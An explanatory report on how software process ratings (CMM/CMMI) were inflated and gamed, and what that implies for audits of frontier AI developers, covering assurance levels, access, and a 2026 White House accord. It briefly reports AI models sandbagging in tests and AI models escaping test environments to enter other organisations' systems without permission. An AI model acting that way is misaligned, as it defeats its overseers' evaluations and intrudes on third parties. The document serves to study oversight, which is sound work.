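# Inflated and gamed software process ratings, and what they imply for audits of frontier AI developers

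## How a software process rating is made and why contracts came to depend on it

A software process rating is a number from 1 to 5 that describes how well an organisation manages software development. The scale is part of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a list of good practices that the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1991 with funding from the US Department of Defense. A successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), replaced it in the 2000s and is still in use. The US military was the first to use the ratings, to help it choose contractors. By the early 2000s, private companies in the United States and Europe were also using them to choose among software firms in India and elsewhere that they knew little about.

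Suppliers exaggerated their ratings, some appraisers sold ratings, and the Defense Department found contractors working below the level they had earned. This history is relevant to audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. In these audits, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices on safety and security. As with software process ratings, people who cannot examine a company themselves have to trust someone who has.

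### What the number measures

The rating concerns how people work, and only indirectly the software they produce. *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991), which introduced the CMM, defines a software process as the activities, methods and practices that people use to develop and maintain software and its plans, designs and test cases. It distinguishes an organisation's capability, meaning the range of results it can expect from following its process, from its performance, meaning the results its projects actually get. The numerical rating grades maturity, meaning how fully the organisation has worked out its process and how consistently its projects apply it.

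Paulk and colleagues stated as a premise that more mature software processes lead to better results. If that holds, projects in a maturing organisation should finish closer to their targets for date and cost, with less variation around them, and the targets themselves should improve. An appraiser under the CMM looked for the practices and did not test the finished software, so a rating indicated good results only if the premise held. Later studies of software quality tested that premise.

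Practitioners call the number a maturity level, and they call levels 4 and 5 high maturity. The names below are those of 1991.

| Level | Name | How the organisation works | One practice at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Success depends on individuals, and projects drop their plans in a crisis | None required |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managers track cost and schedule and can repeat an earlier success on a similar project | Staff estimate the size of a program by a written procedure |
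| 3 | Defined | The whole organisation has one documented process, which each project adapts | Colleagues review one another's work for defects |
| 4 | Managed | Managers set numerical goals for quality and control the work by measurement | Staff record measurements from all projects in a shared database |
| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to keep changing the process | Teams trace defects to their causes and pass the lesson to other projects |

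Each level from 2 upwards consists of several "key process areas". Each area has goals, and each goal has practices that serve it. At level 2, for example, one area is project planning. One of its goals is a plan that covers the work realistically, and one practice that serves this goal is estimating size by a written procedure. Paulk and colleagues explained that a document saying only that "George does our size estimation" would not count. To reach a level, an organisation has to meet every goal of every area in it. It may do so in its own way, but the appraisal team then has to judge whether an unfamiliar way of working achieves the same end. The rating is a single number, but it therefore depends a good deal on the team's discretion.

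The top two levels of the scale were partly conjecture. In 1991 Paulk and colleagues knew of a few software projects that worked at level 4 or 5 but no organisations that did, and they described those levels by analogy with other industries. A decade later, level 5 was the rating private buyers most wanted to see.

### From an Air Force questionnaire to a commercial product

The scale was created to help the US military choose software suppliers. In the 1980s the Air Force and other parts of the Defense Department were contracting out more and more software and could not tell which companies to pick, according to *Bursting the CMM Hype*, an investigation for the magazine CIO (Koch, 2004). Carnegie Mellon won the bid to create an institute, the SEI, that would improve the vetting of suppliers. In 1986 the SEI hired Watts Humphrey, formerly IBM's software development chief. Humphrey thought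 the Air Force was working on the wrong problem, since its projects were in trouble no matter who did the work. He thought it would be better to improve how contractors worked, not just how the military evaluated their proposals.

Humphrey brought a framework from IBM, where Ron Radice and colleagues had adapted it from a five-stage grid of quality management by Philip Crosby of ITT. Crosby's work drew on the statistical quality control that manufacturers had developed since the 1930s.

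The first product was a questionnaire of 101 yes-or-no questions for contractors, published in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987). Of the questions, 85 dealt with organisation and process and 16 with tools. A typical question was whether the organisation reviewed its code. To qualify for a level, a project needed a yes to at least 80% of all the questions for that level and the levels below it, and to at least 90% of a smaller set marked with an asterisk. The organisation's level was the average over the projects examined. According to a footnote, the percentages were arbitrary and served to keep results consistent.

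Bidders received the questions in advance, with the request for proposals. Humphrey and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a public process that contractors could prepare for and hoped that preparing would make them better at the work. But some contractors prepared only to pass. "It was easy to cram for the test," Jesse Martak, who had headed a development group in the defence arm of Westinghouse, told Koch.

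Koch blamed the trouble on the questionnaire format, which rewarded skill at filling in forms. The 1987 method was somewhat stricter than a questionnaire alone. It called for a trained team to visit each bidder, normally for at least three working days, and ask for evidence behind the answers that decided the level. Part of the weakness probably came from how people used the questionnaire. Paulk and colleagues complained four years later that too many people had mistaken it for the model itself, when the SEI had meant it as a simple tool for finding areas that needed work.

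In 1991 the SEI therefore published the full model and, in Koch's account, added lead appraisers, experienced practitioners whom it trained and authorised to check that companies did what they said they did. Martak told Westinghouse's management that appraisals had changed and that with a good lead appraiser, "you can't fake it out."

The 1991 model served two purposes from the start. An organisation could examine itself to find out what to improve, in what the SEI called a software process assessment. A government buyer could examine bidders to see which posed the least risk, in a software capability evaluation. Teams followed much the same steps in both cases and graded against the same levels. But bidders had a strong incentive to hide the faults that a manager seeking improvement would want to find. The level a supplier later printed in its brochure generally came from an appraisal it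 had arranged itself.

CMMI followed about ten years after the CMM. By then several maturity models were competing, and the sponsors wanted a single one that covered both software and systems engineering, as the Defense Department official Mark Schaeffer recalled in his 2005 presentation *DoD and CMMI*. The SEI planned to finish replacing the CMM by December 2005. The model later passed to a separate organisation, the CMMI Institute. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, acquired the institute in 2016, according to the blog post *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) Institute* (2025).

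The current edition has an AI component. Version 3.0 appeared in April 2023 (CMMI Institute, *CMMI Model & Viewer Release Notes*, 2023), and version 4.0, the CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM) Model, followed in 2026. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) describes AIM as a view of the model for organisations that want to adopt AI in a structured and responsible way. AIM has its own appraisals and lead appraisers. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* names IBM Consulting as sponsor of the working group that wrote the new content and as one of three companies evaluated in the pilot. The other two were the Indian outsourcing firm Infosys and a US government contractor, and none of the three is a frontier AI developer.

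Anyone could read and copy the 1991 model, but the CMMI Institute now sells subscriptions to the text, so a buyer must pay to find out exactly what a level 3 rating required of a supplier. The ordinary subscription leaves out the AI material, according to the institute's *CMMI Model Access Updates 2026* (2026).

### One appraisal from start to finish

When Koch was writing, the official procedure for CMMI was the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001). Its three phases are preparing for the appraisal, conducting it and reporting the results.

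An appraisal starts with a sponsor, usually a senior manager of the organisation that wants the rating. The sponsor and the lead appraiser agree on the aims, the budget and the scope. The scope covers the parts of the model that the appraisal team will use and the part of the company it will examine, called the organisational unit. This unit may be one development centre or one product group, and the rating applies only to that unit. The CMMI Institute's *Ensuring Accuracy in Organizational Scoping* makes the lead appraiser responsible for recording which unit it is, how many people it has and how many projects the team will examine.

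The next step is to choose which projects to examine. In 2004, according to Koch, a team usually looked at a "representative" 10% to 30% of an organization's projects. The CMMI Institute's own computer system now generates the sample under the institute's *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy*.

The lead appraiser then assembles and trains a team, which Koch described as three to seven people from inside the company. According to the CMMI Institute's *Appraisals* page, a benchmark appraisal, the institute's fullest type, now needs at least four people, including the leader.

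Much of the work with documents happens before the team arrives on site. The organisation supplies a first batch of evidence, the team inventories it, and a readiness review follows. *Scars of a SCAMPI Appraisal*, a set of slides about an appraisal in June 2002, reproduces part of one organisation's spreadsheet. Each row pairs a practice in the model with documents meant to show that the organisation follows it. For the practice of holding peer reviews and recording the problems they find, for example, the staff had entered the notice and report of one inspection.

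On site, the team reads more documents, attends presentations and interviews project managers and developers in confidence. The team uses the interviews to check whether the documents match people's daily work. Team members turn their notes into statements about each practice, recording where the organisation falls short and, where it seems useful, where it does well.

The team uses those statements to decide how fully the unit has put each practice into effect. It then uses those decisions to judge the goals, the goals to judge the process areas, and the process areas to set the maturity level. A unit that misses a single level 3 goal stays at level 2, however good the rest may be.

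At the end, the lead appraiser presents the final findings and may meet the executives separately. In the second week of the June 2002 case, interviews took place on Monday and Tuesday, the team deliberated on Wednesday, and the draft findings followed on Thursday and the final findings on Friday. The lead appraiser also sends a record to the owner of the model, which in 2004 was still the SEI. Under CMMI, that record included a disclosure statement naming the people who took part and the projects and parts of the organisation that the team had examined.

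According to Koch, the interviews took one to three weeks, depending on the size of the organisation, and an appraisal cost about $100,000. Building the process behind the rating cost many times that, and the average company took seven years to climb from level 1 to level 5. Koch gave no breakdown of these figures, so they are best read as orders of magnitude, but they show how much a supplier could save by getting the rating without building the process.

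### An appraisal is not a certificate

Suppliers and journalists often spoke of CMM "certification", a word that suggests a body vouches for a company and keeps monitoring it. Koch compared the CMM with ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management. The American National Standards Institute controlled ISO 9000 certification in the United States, and a company had to be reassessed regularly to keep its certificate.

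The SEI authorised the people who performed appraisals, about 220 of them for the CMM in 2004, and received their records. Each rating was one team's finding about one organisational unit at one time. "We weren't chartered to be policemen," said Will Hayes, the quality manager of the SEI's appraisal programme. Humphrey told Koch that nobody had asked the SEI to become a governing body, and doubted that it would help, since buyers would still have to check suppliers for themselves.

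So a buyer who read "CMM level 5 certified" was likely to assume, wrongly, that some body had guaranteed the rating. Today's system is closer to certification, but not quite the same. The CMMI Institute certifies lead appraisers, and its *Adoption Guidance* presents a benchmark appraisal as a route to "formal recognition". The institute publishes an organisation's level only if the organisation agrees.

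### How the number became a condition of bidding

Koch reported that by 2004 many US government agencies, including the Defense Department, required bidders to hold at least level 3. Level 3 is a natural minimum because it is the first level at which the whole organisation shares one documented process, which gives a buyer some reason to expect the next project to resemble the last.

The Defense Department's position was odder than Koch's wording suggests. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, a 2007 article by four defence officials and analysts, including Schaeffer and Osiecki, states that the department had never issued a policy requiring any maturity level. But many of its acquisition programmes asked for levels in their requests for proposals. The requirement seems to have spread from one purchasing office to the next, without a central decision that anyone could later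 revise.

Outsourcing customers looked for a level 5 rating. Executives in America and Europe faced dozens of unfamiliar suppliers and needed a quick way to shorten the list. "Level 5 was once a differentiator, but now it is a condition," Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life, told Koch. Callahan would still consider some young firms at level 3 or 4, but they would have to do more to convince him. Computerworld's *What's in a CMM rating?* reported that Farmers Insurance Group in Los Angeles dealt only with level 5 suppliers, on the orders of its chief information officer.

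That article, from about 2003, also gives an early count, credited to the SEI and the research firm Gartner. About 70 companies worldwide had publicly acknowledged reaching level 5, and about 50 of them were in India. There had been none in 1991. The increase doesn't prove that anything was wrong, because a company that started when the model came out and took seven years to reach level 5 could have done so honestly by the end of the decade.

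Firms outside India also felt pressure to get rated. In *Analysing the Organisational Risk and Change of CMM Software Process Improvement*, Marcias-Garza and Heeks studied how Softtek, a Mexican company serving foreign clients, reached the highest level. They noted that suppliers in developing countries adopted such schemes because software work done at a distance involves so much uncertainty.

The centre of the market has since moved to China. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) counts 5,120 appraisals in 2025, up from 4,548 the year before. China accounted for 79.4% of the appraised units, the United States for 9.5% and India for 6.8%; Mexico came fourth with 0.7%. Some 72% of the units had no more than 50 staff, and nearly 90% had no more than 100.

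In 2025, 75% of appraisals (roughly 3,800) were at level 3 and 24% (roughly 1,200) were at level 5. Levels 1, 2 and 4 together made up the remaining 1%. If appraisals simply recorded where organisations stood, one would expect a fair number at level 2 on their way to 3, and at level 4 on their way to 5. The institute describes levels 3 and 5 as the most widely "chosen", which is accurate because an organisation picks a target level and commissions an appraisal against it. Buyers were asking for the same two levels in 2004. One would expect this pattern if contracts had caused it, though the figures cannot show that they did.

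A fall in American appraisals also suggests that demand for ratings depends on federal contracting. The CMMI Institute attributes the fall mainly to a government shutdown and to the disruption of federal contracting by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

### Inflation, gaming and the people who investigated them

A rating that determines which companies may bid for contracts is worth money to them, whatever it measures. Certification inflation occurs when ratings rise, or companies claim them more widely, without a matching rise in what the ratings are meant to measure. Assessment gaming is effort that an organisation spends on passing the assessment rather than on the quality the assessment is meant to show. Either can happen without the other. A company that advertises one department's level 5 as though it covered the whole firm is inflating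 the rating, even if the department earned it fairly. Rehearsing staff before the appraisal interviews is gaming, even if the company would have passed anyway. Inflation is harder to demonstrate than gaming because it requires a measure of the underlying quality that doesn't come from the appraisal.

Two inquiries supply most of the testimony about how far these abuses went. One is Koch's article, which CIO published on 1 March 2004 for executives who buy information technology. American and European companies were then rushing to send software work abroad, and Koch wanted to know how much they could trust the ratings they relied on. Koch interviewed lead appraisers, SEI officials, suppliers and customers, and searched a news database for companies' claims about their levels. Several of the most damaging accounts come from appraisers who would not give their names, and appraisers have interests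 of their own when they talk about rivals. Humphrey and two serving SEI officials, however, spoke on the record. The article can establish that certain abuses happened, but not how often.

The other inquiry came from the Defense Department, which sponsored CMMI jointly with the National Defense Industrial Association, a contractors' group. Officials had noticed that purchasing staff expected more of a supplier's maturity level than it could deliver, and that some suppliers did not behave as their level implied. On 7 and 8 September 2005 the association held a workshop on the use of CMMI in acquisition. Schaeffer, then the department's director of systems engineering, presented the workshop's conclusions that November. In the spring of 2006 a government team reviewed the workshop's list of problems, confirmed and extended it, and sent recommended changes to the committee that steers the model.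 The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work for the department, then collected data to compare suppliers' claimed ratings with the performance observed on their programmes.

Schaeffer and colleagues published the outcome in the summer of 2007 in the department's magazine, Defense AT&L. As sponsors of the model, they had little to gain from finding fault with it, which makes the faults they listed more credible, but they also had a reason to present the repairs as a success. They reported that the agency's data confirmed the mismatch between ratings and performance but included none of the figures, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

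## How frontier AI developers are audited at the end of 2026

Anyone buying software in the early 1990s could look up the practices that a rating stood for, and the SEI had trained people to check them. Audits of AI developers still lack that basis. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found no set of audit criteria for frontier AI that was universally accepted or detailed enough. The paper surveys the field in detail and proposes changes to it. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models or sell assurance about them, so some of the people making these proposals would also do the work they recommend.

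### What an audit adds to an evaluation

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it a set of hacking problems and counting how many it solves. Verification checks a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit uses both to assess a company. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their definition also requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information. It excludes a company's internal audit department and researchers who probe a chatbot through its public website.

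An evaluator may correctly find that a developer's main chatbot reliably refuses to help with weapons and still know little about the danger. If the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on poorly protected machines, a thief can copy them and run the model without its safeguards. An auditor of the whole company would have to look at how it stores the weights, who can approve a release, and which models it uses only internally.

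The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. Deciding which harms are very significant takes a lot of judgement, so the comparison supports the list only modestly.

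By this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025, when the survey closed. Several organisations were doing parts of it.

### Who does the work

Two of the best-known private evaluators are METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, do similar work for their governments.

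METR has come closest to auditing a frontier AI developer. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the work people gave them, and so judged a company's own argument about risk, as an auditor would. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and although a rival knows what to look for, it has a commercial interest in the results.

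The British and American institutes test models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that the tests revealed. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to a briefing by the accounting firm EY. An executive order of 2 June then formalized pre-release review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the order requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

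The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for these models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to release it. Because the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished, customers have little way of knowing how the government tested a model. Developers also have reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress notes that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access.

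Conventional security auditing is more established than AI auditing. Some security auditors are penetration testers, whom a company hires to break into its systems and report how they did it. Others check whether a company's security controls exist and work. An AI developer needs both to protect its weights and its customers' data. It also faces threats specific to AI, such as an attacker planting harmful material in the training data. Brundage and colleagues want the lead AI auditor to see the security auditors' findings, even when the security auditors work under a separate contract. Otherwise, each may assume the other is covering these threats.

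### What assessors can see, and on whose terms

People in the field describe an assessor's access to a model as black-box, gray-box or white-box.

- With **black-box** access, the assessor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does.
- With **white-box** access, the assessor can study the model from the inside, including its weights and the signals that pass through it as it computes, and may be able to retrain it.
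- **Gray-box** access lies in between, and its borders are loose. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, a gray-box assessor can remove all of a system's safeguards and see samples of the logs from training and testing, but doesn't have the full view inside.

How much access an assessor has determines which questions they can answer. Testing a model with its safety filters on reveals little about what someone could do after getting round them, so an assessor needs a version without them to test the worst case. Some models may also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability in a test. An assessor who sees only a model's answers may find it hard to tell whether it is sandbagging or can't do the task.

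Access to the company matters as much as access to the model. An auditor may need incident reports, records of who used how much computing power, notes from the meetings where managers approved a release, and interviews with staff. Developers have some good reasons to be careful about access, since weights are worth stealing, and privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain data. Other industries deal with similar problems by having outsiders work on company premises or on devices that the company monitors.

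A newer method uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where an assessor can test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

In December 2025, evaluators had far less access than an auditor would want. Brundage and colleagues found that most had only the access ordinary users had, while a few got early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen internal documents and models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Gray-box and white-box access remained rare.

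Developers largely set the terms of outside evaluations. They negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and could influence when the work took place, what it covered and what was made public. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

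A CMM appraiser also settled the scope with the company, but then had to find evidence for every goal in the published model up to the level being assessed. An AI evaluator has no comparable list to cite when a developer declines to show something. Some progress has been made towards common terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, and a new body, the AI Evaluator Forum, has drafted a standard, AEF-1, for such contracts. Evaluators who follow it must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

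### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. Readers used to maturity levels could easily misread this scale. A CMM level 5 was a judgement on the supplier, whereas AAL-4 would describe only how thorough the audit was. An audit at a high level could conclude, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards were very poor.

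| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can see | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 | What the audit cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, and filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Already | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
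| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access to the main systems; safety documents, computing records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process and interview all relevant staff | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
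| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure and short-notice inspections | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. Even the cheapest audit would cost at least three times the $100,000 that Koch reported for a CMM appraisal in 2004, before adjusting for inflation.

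At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and tries some attacks on the safeguards. The auditor also reads what the company provides and interviews key staff about who reports to whom, but takes the company's word for most other things. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit at all.

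An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and examines the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. The auditor also uses a statistical fingerprint of the model to help confirm that customers are using the same model, and reviews safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor reads release checklists and decision records, then asks staff in different departments how decisions are actually made. These checks should expose carelessness and catch a company that reports only its favourable results.

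The organisational half of AAL-2 uses documents and interviews, much as a CMM appraisal did. AAL-2 also tests the product, and it takes months where an appraisal took weeks. But it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor and that the sampled areas are typical. The suppliers Koch wrote about in 2004 give some reason to doubt those assumptions when a lot of money depends on the result.

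The two upper levels are for audits where that assumption is unsafe. At AAL-3, auditors stay for years and review major decisions, such as the start of a large training run, as managers make them. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several teams with no ties to one another check the same company, inspectors arrive unannounced, and technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power the company has not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

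The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI for now, and says the leading developers should soon move up to AAL-2. It predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. That date has passed, but a forecast of feasibility does not establish whether any developer has completed an AAL-2 audit.

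### European and state rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this evaluation if the new model is no riskier than an established reference model, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. Because the commitment is to evaluate models, a developer could meet it without an audit of the company.

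California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. As signed, the law did not require them to commission an audit. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act.

Brundage and colleagues compared these texts with their own four kinds of risk. They judged that the European code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence. The two state laws, they found, fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms. An auditor who checked only for compliance with state law would therefore miss some of what the proposed audits are meant to find.

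### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

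1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

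Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration's new AI task force had told developers to report such behaviour.

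The accord created no legal duties, though its text allows that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a self-regulatory framework.

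The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

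The accord also leaves open what kind of auditor a developer must sign with. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, objects that it does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and customers could still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

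Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The article discloses this. The objection is still fair, and it fits Mascellino's description of the terms, which require only an independent "auditor or evaluator". It is also unclear who would count as independent in a field this small, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit a developer have worked for one or own shares in one.

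Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of assessors' work. The article cites a new joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the AI Underwriting Company as a sign of progress. The offering combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

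Another difficulty is that each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Each company sets its own standards, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common ones. Until common standards exist, an auditor's finding that one developer's controls meet its standards would give no assurance that another developer's standards are as strict.

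## What is examined and how long the result stands

Suppliers advertised ratings based on a few projects as though the ratings covered the whole company, and could keep advertising them indefinitely. Auditors of AI developers face similar problems of scope and time, because a developer runs many models at once and keeps changing them.

### From a few projects to a whole company

A rating covered every project in the organisational unit, including those that were not sampled, but nothing outside the unit. Jay Douglass, the SEI's director of business development, told Koch that companies respected this limit and claimed a level only for "this development center or that product group."

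In a search of a news database, Koch found four outsourcing firms, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, claiming "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the appraisals took place, how many projects they covered or who carried them out. Every services company interviewed for the article also claimed that its rating applied across the company, although appraisal teams had examined only 10% to 30% of its projects.

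The vendors argued that a company at level 3 or above has one shared process, so if everyone uses it and an appraisal team finds the sampled projects working at level 5, the remaining projects should be at level 5 too. This argument has some force, because an appraiser who confirms that a shared process exists learns something about projects outside the sample.

A company can have a shared process that many of its projects ignore. Koch also pointed out that the process may have changed since the appraisal, and that the company may have moved into new types of work or bought firms that nobody had appraised. The rating means little for managers and developers outside the sample unless the company trains them to the same standard as those in it.

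In *Resolving CMMI Issues*, written for a conference of CMMI users, Richter (2006) listed the US Defense Department's complaints about its contractors. New projects did not always use the processes that appraisers had examined, and companies did not consistently apply high-maturity practices to a project after winning the contract.

Appraisal teams often examined far less than 10% of a unit's projects. *CMMI Version 1.2 and Beyond* (Phillips, 2005) reports SEI totals of 977 appraisals covering 3,686 projects between April 2002 and August 2005, an average of just under four projects each. Four projects are about 30% of a unit with 13 projects, 10% of one with 40, and 2% of one with 200. Large units were not rare, as about a fifth of the appraised organisations had more than 500 staff in the part appraised.

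*Building a Credible SCAMPI Appraisal Representative Sample*, by Moore and Hayes, described sampling at most four projects as typical, whatever the size of the unit. Hayes was the SEI's quality manager for appraisals.

Some appraisers went much further. In *CMMI V2.0 Random Sample Generation* (2021), on the blog Ask the CMMI Appraiser, lead appraiser and consultant Jeff Dalton recalled an appraisal outside the United States that rated a unit of 50,000 people after looking at one four-person project, and left out planning, requirements and measurement. Dalton named neither the company nor the year, and he competes for business with appraisers who cut corners, so the story is best taken as an example of what the early rules allowed.

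A company could also influence the result before anyone chose a project, by deciding what work the unit included. In Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2011), Dalton told a reader that a unit could leave out all maintenance work. Under older guidance in the CMMI Institute's *Excluded Projects*, a company did not have to list projects outside the chosen business unit as excluded, because the result did not apply to them. This rule is logical, but it only protects a buyer who knows what the unit includes.

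### Why it matters who picks the projects

Suppose a firm has 200 projects, of which 140 (70%) follow the official process. An appraisal team examines 20 of the 200, and the firm passes only if all 20 follow the process.

If the team draws the 20 at random, each has a 70% chance of following the process. The chance that all of them do is about

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%.

Suppose 140 of a firm's 200 projects follow the process, and the firm passes only if all 20 projects examined follow it. If the 20 are drawn at random, the firm has about a 0.05% chance of passing. If the firm picks them itself, it will always pass, and it would still pass if only 20 of its projects followed the process.

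Examining more projects does little to solve this while the firm chooses them. A team that asked for 100 projects would get 100 good ones, and the firm would run out only if the sample exceeded 140. Sample size starts to matter once the firm no longer controls the selection. With a random sample of four projects, the number that teams typically used, the firm would pass about 24% of the time (0.7^4).

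Real appraisals are less clear-cut than this, because appraisal teams judge individual practices and can accept minor weaknesses, and a firm may not know exactly which of its projects would pass. But a manager who has to offer four of 200 projects will usually know of four good ones.

Moore and Hayes likewise thought "we looked at 10 projects and 10,000 artifacts" sounded more impressive than it was, and proposed borrowing a method from experimental statistics. The appraiser first lists the characteristics that might affect whether a project follows the process, such as its size, age, location, customer and complexity. If each has two values (large or small, new or existing and so on), these five characteristics give 32 kinds of project. Eight well-chosen projects are enough to estimate the separate effect of each characteristic, provided that the characteristics do not interact much, but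 four are too few to tell the effects apart.

In the invented data Moore and Hayes used to illustrate the method, location made by far the biggest difference. A firm with that pattern could hide most of its problems by offering projects from its best site. They conceded that even eight projects seemed a lot for one appraisal, and suggested cheaper preliminary appraisals to find which characteristics mattered.

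### Ratings that never expired

Until 2006, companies did not have to be appraised again. Koch wrote that a company could claim its level forever, even if it had changed dramatically since the appraisal. The SEI called an appraisal a "snapshot in time," and most experts thought a company was probably no longer at the same level after two years.

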